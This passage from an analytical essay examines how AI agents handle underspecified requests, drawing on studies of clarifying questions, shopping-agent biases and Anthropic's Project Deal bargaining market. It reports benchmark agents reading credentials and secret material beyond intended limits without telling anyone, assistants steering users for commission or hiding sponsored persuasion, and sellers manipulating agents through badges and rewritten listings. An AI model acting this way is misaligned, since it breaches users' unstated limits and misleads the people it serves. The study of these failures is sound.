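An unstated assumption can also turn out well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five requests whose meaning depended on an ambiguous verb. No model pointed out the ambiguity, but in one case Claude Opus took "finalize" to mean save rather than send, which was the safer reading. A user who saw only that result would have no reason to expect a different reading next time.

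### Showing the plan before the research

Wen and colleagues left out closed commercial systems because these don't reveal all their search steps. Some of those systems involve the user more. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the service may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the work begins. The user can also interrupt it later to change the focus.

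OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* describes how this has worked internally. One model asks about the user's goals and constraints, a model then rewrites her request as a more detailed prompt, and the research model works from that prompt. Developers who build on the research models directly get neither step unless they add it. The guide says that the research model expects a complete prompt and "will not ask for additional context or fill in missing information". Some filling in is still unavoidable, because an agent can't choose which articles on bleeding to read without deciding, at least roughly, what kind of bleeding to look for.

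Whether anyone consults the user can depend on the harness as well as the model, and *AM-Bench* (2026) varies both. A model that rewrites the user's request also has discretion, because it has to supply any details she left out.

An editable plan can show the user some of these assumptions before the agent spends half an hour working from them, and the more specific the plan is, the better this works. The doctor with the tonsillectomy patient would see nothing wrong with "Review the clinical evidence on tranexamic acid for bleeding", but if the plan said "Compare results for bleeding in the lungs, nose and sinuses", she would notice straight away that the throat was missing.

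## Task agents when the user's limits are left unstated

An AI agent with access to someone's files or accounts can produce the right report and still do something along the way that the user would have forbidden. People rarely state these limits in advance. Someone who asks for a sales report will describe what should be in it but may not think to tell the agent to stay out of the personnel files, so the agent has to decide which files it may open.

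### Seven versions of the same job

*AM-Bench* tests what agents do when a request omits information like this. The researchers adapted 48 office and computing jobs, such as merging data, scheduling meetings and setting file permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and each of the other six removes one kind of information or makes it ambiguous: the goal (what to produce), the context (which sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what to leave alone).

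They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. With three attempts at every version, that came to 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

In one job, the agent must find three possible times for a customer meeting across several time zones and draft the invitation. One of its tools fetches a "validation packet", which contains protected credentials and has nothing to do with the job. In the complete version, the request forbids the agent to open the packet, and the tool's description warns about the credentials. In the version with ambiguous constraints, the request forbids only clearly secret material, and the description presents the packet as part of submitting the work. The version with missing constraints includes neither the prohibition nor the warning.

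The researchers counted a run as successful if it was both completed and compliant. A run was completed if the agent produced the right output and took the required steps. It was compliant if the agent stayed within the limits in the complete request, whichever version the agent had received.

| Version of the request | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
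| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Completion fell by an average of 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear, partly because some agents stopped to ask what to produce. It fell by only 2.1 points when the constraints were unclear, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the job about as often as with the complete request, but every finished run broke at least one intended limit.

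### What the finished work doesn't show

A user who sees only the result may have no way to notice that an agent broke the intended limits. In another of the jobs, DeepSeek's larger model wrote a report on server access logs 12 times across two of the harnesses, six times from the complete request and six from the one with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, even though the agent had broken the intended limits in five of the runs, in some cases by reading internal metadata and secret material. These violations were visible only in the log of the agent's actions.

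The researchers scored agents against limits that nobody had told them about, so the 73 points measure the gap between what the agents did and what the user intended, and the compliance figures should not be read as a rate of misconduct. In the meeting request with missing constraints, the user even told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An office temp who hears that and opens the wrong folder may have been careless but has not disobeyed anyone, just as Dworkin's sergeant disobeys no one by choosing poorly when he may pick any five men. The researchers' guidelines for writing these versions allowed such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too. The results therefore can't show how far compliance would have fallen if the requests had simply left the limits out.

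The agents asked for clarification in only 4.9% of runs when the constraints were missing, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing. An agent gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry on without knowing what to avoid, like the research agents that silently assumed a scope.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with a reply. The researchers estimated the effect of a reply by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. For missing goals, estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. For missing constraints, it rises only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents asked so few questions. Both estimates are probably too high, because the researchers assumed that a reply would restore everything missing from the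 request and didn't account for limits the agent had broken before it asked.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. So a company that makes only the harness can strongly affect whether the user learns of a gap.

### When a question is worth asking

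An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a way to decide which questions to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision theory concept of the value of information. The value of a question is the best result the agent can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best result it can expect by acting now.

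The simplest case gives a usable rule. Let q be the probability that the agent's preferred reading of a request is wrong, and L the loss to the user if the agent acts on a wrong reading. If it acts now, the expected loss is qL. If it asks and gets a clear answer, that loss disappears, but the user pays c, the cost of being interrupted and having to reply. The agent should therefore ask when

qL > c.

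(In these terms, Goff's remark about modern communications was that c had fallen.)

An agent is tidying a project folder before the user sends it to a client, and it doesn't know whether she wants dates in the file names. Answering a question would cost her about $2 in time and attention. The agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and changing the names back would cost her $3. The expected loss from guessing is 90 cents, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should guess.

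The agent also finds some old drafts that look safe to delete. It is 95% sure that the user doesn't need them, but if it deletes them and is wrong, she will have to redo $2,000 worth of work. The expected loss from deleting them without asking is $100, and asking costs $2, so it should ask, even though it is much more confident about the drafts than about the file names. With $2,000 at stake, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 1,000.

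The agent could also reduce the loss instead of asking. If it moves the drafts to a folder called "Old drafts" and tells her, a wrong guess costs her perhaps $3 to put right. With a 5% chance of a wrong guess, the expected loss is 15 cents. The agent has to tell her, because if she doesn't know where the drafts went, she may redo the work anyway.

### Where the rule breaks down

The agent has to estimate q itself, and its estimate may be badly wrong. If it puts the chance that the drafts matter at 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20, the expected loss comes out at $1 and it deletes them. An agent scheduling the customer meeting may never consider that the packet could be off limits, which has the same effect as setting q to zero.

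The loss is also hard to estimate if the agent and its developer never observe it. When an agent reads credentials it didn't need, the user still gets a good invitation and is likely to rate the invitation highly. The loss may also fall on someone other than the user, such as a customer whose records the agent opened.

Each question an agent asks tends to annoy the user more than the one before. Suppose that every question would save her $3 on average, but that the annoyance costs her 50 cents for the first, $1 for the second, $1.50 for the third and so on. Five questions would save her $15 and cost her $7.50. But an agent that assumes every question costs 50 cents might ask 20, which would save her $60 and cost her $105. By then she may also be approving its suggestions without reading them, which makes her answers less useful.

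Irreversible acts expose a weakness in relying on averages. The rule treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying $15,000 worth of work as an expected loss of $1.50, which doesn't justify asking a question that costs $2. Over a million such tasks, not asking would save users a net $500,000, but about 100 users would each lose $15,000 worth of work, and the others' savings wouldn't help them. If an agent misjudges a reversible act, it can at least learn from the complaint and undo the act.

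Some choices belong to the user regardless of whether a calculation favors asking her. If the project folder contained her medical records, she could reasonably expect the agent to ask before opening them, even if it was nearly certain she would agree.

### Whether agents can learn to ask well

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agents benefit from asking questions. GPT-4o rewrote 500 real issue reports from open-source software projects, leaving out much of the detail. Agents tried to fix the software from the full report, from the stripped report alone, or from the stripped report with help from a simulated user who knew the missing details. The researchers required agents to ask questions in the last setting because otherwise they almost never did. Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% over the stripped report alone. When it asked questions, Claude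 Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports.

Deciding when to ask was harder. In a second test, each agent received either a full or a stripped report and could choose whether to ask questions. When the prompt said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the stripped reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. With the stronger prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked on 94% of the stripped reports and 93% of the full ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

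The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know, which added to the user's burden without reducing the risk of a mistake.

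Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do well when someone tells them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 software jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The models had to question a simulated client before they built anything. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test on 67 of the 100 jobs. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) similarly found that when frontier models fail on jobs with incomplete instructions, failing to get information from the user is rarely the only cause, because the models also introduce bugs and forget requirements they have already been given.

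Models are less reliable when they decide for themselves whether to ask the user for clarification. According to *CONTRA* (2026), which tested coding agents built on GPT-5.5 and other recent models, methods that leave this decision to the model often fail to ask necessary questions. An older method generates several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary.

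Pranav M R and colleagues instead trained an assistant, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, to ask the most useful questions. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. It then wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it recovered. For each request, the researchers compared 32 attempts and adjusted the assistant towards those that did better than average.

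When each assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the training improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses.

The improvement carried over to real people. For each of a series of photographs, 76 participants wrote a request for a matching image, then answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per photograph, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and got images that were somewhat closer to the original. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner. However, the trained assistant asked longer questions, and participants read and wrote more words in total, so counting only the questions understates their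 effort.

The model was worse at learning when to stop asking questions. When the researchers let it decide whether to ask simulated users another question, it asked too few and recovered fewer details. This isn't very surprising, since the reward counted the details recovered but not the burden of asking for them. In the study with real people, the assistant kept asking until the participants decided to stop.

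Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer. A user who has never thought about which files an agent should leave alone can't answer so easily. Rewarding an assistant for recovering the details of a picture also doesn't obviously teach it to ask about limits on its own conduct.

### How often coding agents ask in practice

Simulated users can't show how agents behave in ordinary use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from developers who agreed to share them. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Developers interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on their work in 45.7%, often to correct it or report that it had failed. These developers were early adopters and may not be typical, and about 69% of the data came from one product, Anthropic's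 Claude Code.

Anthropic's own study of Claude Code seems more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex goals, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the pauses and asked about a vague request in only 13%.

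The two studies are compatible, because most turns don't involve the most complex goals. Even on those goals, if the reasons were distributed the same way, Claude would have asked about a vague request in only about 2% of turns (13% of 16.4%). Neither study shows whether agents asked when they should have. To measure that, researchers would need to know which requests left out something that mattered to the user.

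Developers may not want agents to ask them many more questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task at the outset and instead refined their requests as they went. This suits programming, where a developer can review a draft and discard it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, only about 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions that developers saved. But if an agent reads a password while working, the developer can't undo that by discarding the draft.

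### Questions that steer the user

Even a well-timed question isn't neutral, because the assistant decides what to ask and which answers to offer. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a programming project in which a coding agent asked its supervisor 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the work as it stood or stop. The biggest improvements came after the supervisor questioned a limit the agent had claimed, or sent it to look at a different part of the system. Someone who had picked from the agent's options might have stopped much earlier.

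Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, work out mathematically how far an assistant can steer a user through questions alone. In their model, the assistant gains more from some options than from others. Each question divides the remaining options into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value to her. She can judge these averages but doesn't yet know what each option is worth. The questions continue until one option remains.

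Suppose that, after paying for the room, the user would be $90 better off at the hotel ten minutes' walk from the conference, $60 better off at the conference hotel, and no better off at the one by the tram. The assistant earns a commission on the conference hotel, so it asks, "Would you like the conference hotel, or shall we look at the others?" The other two are worth $45 to her on average, so she takes the conference hotel and ends up $30 worse off than with her best choice. If the assistant had asked about the tram hotel first, she would have turned it down, because the other two average $75, and then picked the one within walking distance.

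Both conversations would seem reasonable to the user. Banchio and colleagues show that, in their model, she never has reason to wish she had answered an earlier question differently, even though the assistant chose the questions.

This kind of steering has limits. The assistant can never steer the user to an option that is worth less to her than the average of all the options, so no series of questions would get her into the tram hotel. The assistant also doesn't know what each option is worth to her. If it always follows the same plan, that plan will fail with some users, so its best strategy is to choose its recommendations partly at random. Even then, it can guarantee only 1/(n − 1) of what it would gain if it knew the user's tastes perfectly, where n is the number of options. With 11 hotels, that is a tenth. It may do much better with most users, especially if it remembers their past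 bookings.

The model is theoretical and involved no real users, who can ask to see the whole list. Steering can also be helpful. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio describes an assistant that asks the user whether she prefers meat or fish, whether she wants something elegant or informal, and what her budget is before it recommends a restaurant. These questions may lead her to a good restaurant or to one that has paid for attention, depending on how well the assistant's interests match hers (Aghion and Tirole's α), which she can't tell from the questions.

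Users often resist an assistant's steering. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT conversations, found that users followed the system's steering in 18.3% of turns and went against it in 24.6%. The remaining turns contained no attempt to steer. Users therefore followed about 43% of the attempts, though many of these may have been harmless suggestions about what to discuss next.

Questions can also affect what users bring up themselves. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people who used a health assistant designed to ask for context mostly replied to what it asked. With an ordinary assistant, they more often volunteered something of their own or changed the subject. Some questions aren't meant to help the user. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) includes instructions for a customer-service chatbot to answer the customer and then, when the moment seems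 right, ask about a topic chosen in advance.

The wording of an agent's question also affects whether users reveal unstated limits. If the agent scheduling the customer meeting had borrowed the tool's description and asked, "Shall I get the validation packet to complete the submission?", most users would probably have said yes. Asking "Is there anything here I shouldn't open?" would have let the user name a limit the agent didn't know about.

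## Shopping agents and what settles the purchase

A shopping agent asked to "order me a new office lamp" may have hundreds to choose from in a large shop, so it has a lot to decide even if it doesn't bargain over the price. Researchers can find out what settles its choice by changing one thing about the shop at a time and checking whether the agent buys a different lamp.

### Eight products on one page

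*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests shopping agents in a simulated shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). The shop stocks eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. A search brings up eight listings, taken from Amazon and arranged in two rows of four, each with a price, an average rating, a number of reviews and sometimes a badge. The agent receives a screenshot of the page, explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart. It can't open a listing to read more, so the test leaves out much of real shopping but isolates the choice between listings.

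The October 2025 version of the paper gives its main results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all run without extended reasoning. These models are now old, but a later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and describes the same broad patterns. The patterns therefore seem to have persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

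### Purchases with a right answer

In some of the tests, only one of the eight listings met the request. The request might be for a fitness watch on a $25 budget, or for a pink stapler. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes on these tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 got the colour wrong 3.8% of the time.

In other tests, the request stated no requirement, and the eight listings were identical except for their price or rating. Hardly anyone would want to pay more for the same thing, so these tests also have a right answer. When one listing was 10% cheaper than the rest, the three main models failed to choose it at most 1.2% of the time. When it was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9.3% of the time and the other two 1% or less.

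Small differences in rating caused more errors. When one listing's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a different one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time. Newer models usually made fewer errors, but the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed this test only 6.7% of the time. The agents' explanations show that some had not noticed the difference. Others noticed it and bought another listing anyway, sometimes on the grounds that its price or rating was the "standard" one.

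### What a place on the page is worth

Most shopping requests have no single right answer. To study these, Allouah and colleagues told the agent that the user hadn't specified any requirements and that it should use its best judgment about what would suit a typical person. For each kind of product, they created 500 versions of the page by randomly changing the order of the eight listings, which ones had badges, and their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. So if position or badges consistently affect what the agent picks, the quality of the products can't be the reason.

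They analysed the results with a logit model, a standard way of describing choices among several options. Each product j gets a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)].

If all eight products have a score of 0, each has a 12.5% chance of being chosen. If one of them is in a position with a coefficient of 0.5, its score rises to 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, its chance becomes 1.65 / (1.65 + 7), or about 19%, and the chance for each of the others falls to 11.6%, although the user said nothing about where on the page her lamp should be.

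The real effects were mostly larger than this. The coefficient for being in the top row rather than the bottom one was 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the columns mattered as well. With eight otherwise equal products, the published coefficients give each position roughly these shares:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
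| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

No position is best for every model. A seller in the top left corner does extremely well with GPT-4.1 and slightly worse than chance with Claude Sonnet 4.

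When products are equally good, position bias matters a great deal to the sellers but doesn't cost the user anything. It costs the user money when it outweighs a real difference between them. The coefficients for GPT-4.1 imply that a lamp priced at $19 in the top row is as likely to sell as the same lamp at $10 in the bottom row.

That figure can't apply to identical lamps. The same coefficients imply that a 10% discount on one of eight identical listings would raise its share from 12.5% to only 14.5%, yet GPT-4.1 found the discounted listing almost 99% of the time. The coefficients are averages over choices between products that differ in several ways. Position probably matters little when one product is plainly better and much more when the comparison is hard, which is also when the user most needs the agent's judgment.

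Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce their position bias much, and neither did replacing the screenshot with a plain text list. The list did change which positions they favoured. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to buy the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to buy the third. Telling the agents to ignore position and put price first made them much more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained.

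Allouah and colleagues conclude that the fix probably has to come from system design. The harness could, for example, shuffle the listings before the model receives them. No seller could then gain by buying a better place on the page, but each purchase would still depend partly on the shuffle. This would be no easier for the user to see, because position bias shows up only when someone repeats the same purchase many times with the listings rearranged.

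### Badges and rewritten descriptions

The shop and its sellers can also influence what the agent buys. In ACES, the badge with the strongest effect was "Overall Pick", the shop's own endorsement. For a product that would otherwise sell 10% of the time, the badge raised the share to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The badge carried no information because the researchers had assigned it at random. In a real shop it might reflect sales or low return rates, and following it could be reasonable. But the user asked for her assistant's judgment, and an assistant that relies on the badge lets the shop make part of the choice, much like a legal agent who lets a substitute decide.

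A "Sponsored" label had a small effect in the other direction, lowering the same 10% share to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Advertising can still help a product, because sponsors mainly buy a better position. With GPT-4.1, a sponsored product that moved from the bottom row to the top would go from 10% to about 20% despite the label, before counting the effect of pushing another product down. Low-stock labels had little or no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to choose the product.

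Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions to suit the agents. For each kind of product, Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials and picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They asked a second model, such as GPT-4.1, to improve its description without inventing features, then repeated the 200 trials with the listings in the same positions. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

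Results varied widely around the averages. The new description made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and buyer. The other six had large gains, including 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewriting model was given every competitor's market share, which a real seller would have to estimate, and competing sellers didn't rewrite their descriptions in response.

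A better description may give the agent useful information, so some of these changes could have helped the user. But the mousepad, its price and its rating stayed the same. If its seller can gain more than 20 points by rewording the listing, neither the user nor the assistant's developer fully controls how the agent uses its discretion.

### The same taste for every customer

Allouah and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials for each kind of product, changing only the products' positions, and measured which ones the agents bought. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness watch, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. The agents never bought some products, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

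The prompt probably explains part of this concentration. Suppose 60% of users would prefer one stapler and 40% another. If they shopped for themselves, the two would sell in those proportions. An agent that buys what suits a typical person could reasonably buy the more popular one every time. That stapler would then take the whole market, and 40% of users would get their second choice. They would still receive a good stapler and have little reason to ask about the other one. An agent that knew what its user had bought before might do better, but the experiments didn't test that.

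Even this shared preference can change suddenly. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares for the same catalogue changed substantially, and the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. Sellers' sales would jump or collapse without the sellers having changed anything. A user who reorders the same kind of product every few months might get a different brand after an update and assume that the agent had found a better deal.

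Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or outside evaluators publish a profile of each model's position bias and its sensitivity to price, ratings and badges, and update it with each release. This would help sellers and regulators more than ordinary users, few of whom would check the profile before buying something. It could also help a company choose a model for its shopping service.

### Human shoppers are biased too

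One could object that people also click on the first result, fall for "best seller" labels and miss small discounts, so agents are no worse than the shoppers they replace, and they save time. ACES has no human comparison, but two other projects do.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a tool that changes a web page before the agent receives it. In a mock online shop, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and ten nudging messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" They added each message to one product, to the other, or to neither. Across all their experiments, they tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 80,000 trials.

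Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same products. On average, the order of the products changed people's probability of choosing one by 4 percentage points, ratings changed it by 5, price by 9.4 and nudges by 9.9. The largest effect on agents was more than 90 points.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, partly because it counts sensible reactions along with silly ones. Buying the cheaper of two similar products is usually a good idea, so a strong response to price is not a bias in the way a strong response to order is. People also vary more than copies of one model do. If a small price cut changes the minds of 10 people in 100, the average effect is 10 percentage points. The same cut may change the choices of almost all of a hundred copies, or almost none. A big average effect can therefore mean that the agents are alike, rather than especially gullible. But their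 similarity also means that anyone who finds a message that works on one copy can use it on all of them.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* reports results more favorable to agents. Wadi and Ma (2026), who posted the paper in August 2026 and revised it in October, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. They looked at which listings the shopper inspected as well as which one it chose. The agents searched more extensively than people do. A low rank made them less likely to inspect a listing, as it does with people, but the effect was smaller. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list.

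These findings are compatible with those from ABxLab, where both product pages were already open and the agent only had to compare them. An agent can easily keep opening listings after a person would have gotten bored and stopped scrolling. But when it has to choose between them, it may rely on much cruder rules than a person would. Cherep and colleagues describe the models' rules of thumb as simple and brittle.

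Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort, and that more effort reduced the penalty for being in the middle in every model that had one. The position effects in ACES may therefore be larger than those of an agent that reasons at length before it buys. But extra reasoning takes time and costs money, and in many services the developer decides how much to use, so a setting the user has never heard of could affect which lamp she gets.

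The objection is partly right, because people are biased and agents may well do better at looking past the first few results. But a person who buys the first lamp she likes knows she didn't look at the others, and she can go back if it turns out to be ugly. If an agent does the same thing for her, she knows only that it bought a lamp. An agent's mistakes also repeat for everyone who uses the same model, while human mistakes vary from one shopper to the next.

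A user can take back some of this discretion by stating her preferences. Cherep and colleagues gave agents short descriptions of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget", and found that the agents treated these preferences almost as hard rules. This fits the ACES result that an instruction about price had a strong effect. But an agent may take such a preference too literally. A user on a tight budget might gladly pay 50 cents more for a lamp with much better ratings, and an agent that treats her remark as a rule would buy the cheaper one.

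### When a person makes the purchase

Many people use an assistant for advice and then buy the product themselves. In *The price of advice*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal (2025) tested how this affects what people spend. According to their article in ProMarket, the Center's publication, they gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Participants could keep whatever they didn't spend, so they had a reason to care about the price.

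The researchers assigned them at random to ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search. The difference was largest for the instructed version of ChatGPT, at just over one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings.

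Zac and Gal give two explanations for the extra spending. The chatbots directed people towards established brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's search tends to favour products that sell well. The steering chatbot also used slightly warmer and more positive language. A chatbot asked one participant who wanted a black T-shirt whether they wouldn't prefer something "a little more premium". Trust doesn't explain the spending, because people who used a chatbot reported less trust than those who used search. They also found the task harder.

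The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to raise spending, so users can end up paying more even if nobody intended it. It is less certain whether they are worse off. An Amazon rating is a rough measure of quality, and a buyer who gives a T-shirt five stars may be judging it against its price. Some people also like familiar brands and would pay another euro for one. But the users didn't ask for well-known brands, and without a second list to compare with the chatbot's, they couldn't easily tell that it had left out cheaper ones.

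Advertising makes an assistant's discretion harder to notice. In two experiments with 2,012 people, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Labelling these books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbots' persuasiveness, and when the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, people detected it less than 10% of the time. A shopper who sees the label learns that somebody paid to promote the book, but can't tell which parts of the chatbot's advice she would have received anyway.

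## Project Deal, where AI agents bargained without checking back

Unlike a shopping agent that picks from a fixed list of products, an agent that bargains can change the price, so it also has to decide what to offer and when to give way. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes how, in December 2025, the company had its Claude models make these decisions for 69 employees who were buying and selling their own belongings.

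### One interview, four markets

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became standing instructions for that person's agent. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

The market ran for a week in the company's Slack workspace. Agents took turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They never checked with their users, even for approval of a final price. (Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.) Each agent therefore had to decide alone which items to pursue, what to ask or offer first, when to concede, and when to accept.

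One participant, Mikaela, told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. She had knowingly given it discretion in Dworkin's strong sense, because she set no standard apart from the price limit. Other participants left gaps in their instructions by accident. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had guessed his taste well but didn't know what he had at home, and a single question would have prevented the purchase.

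Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning people handed over the goods. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

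### What the stronger model was worth

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. That is a big difference, because the average agent in the real market took part in only about five, counting each deal for both the buyer and the seller. But more deals aren't always better for the user, since buying the second snowboard also counted as a deal.

The same items often sold in more than one market, which let Anthropic compare prices. Across all four markets, Opus earned an average of $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These gains are 12% to 13% of the mean price of $20.05. They are more than 20% of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because a few expensive items raise both the average gain and the average price.

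Some individual gaps were much larger. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled halfway. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. Both agents represented the same owner, so the agent seems to have chosen even the opening price.

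The models didn't bargain with randomly chosen partners, so the average price gap may overstate the value of Opus's haggling if Opus was also better at finding keen buyers. The participants were a small, self-selected group of employees of the company that made the models, and they traded with colleagues using money their employer had given them. At roughly $2.50 a deal, someone with Haiku would have lost about $13 over five deals. People selling a car to a stranger would probably give fuller instructions and look harder at the result.

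### What the participants could tell

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06.

These averages could hide some complaints. If the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, a deal that was too good for an Opus buyer would cancel out one that was too good for an Opus seller. Satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and people were only 0.2 points more satisfied with deals by Opus on a seven-point scale, which was not a statistically significant difference.

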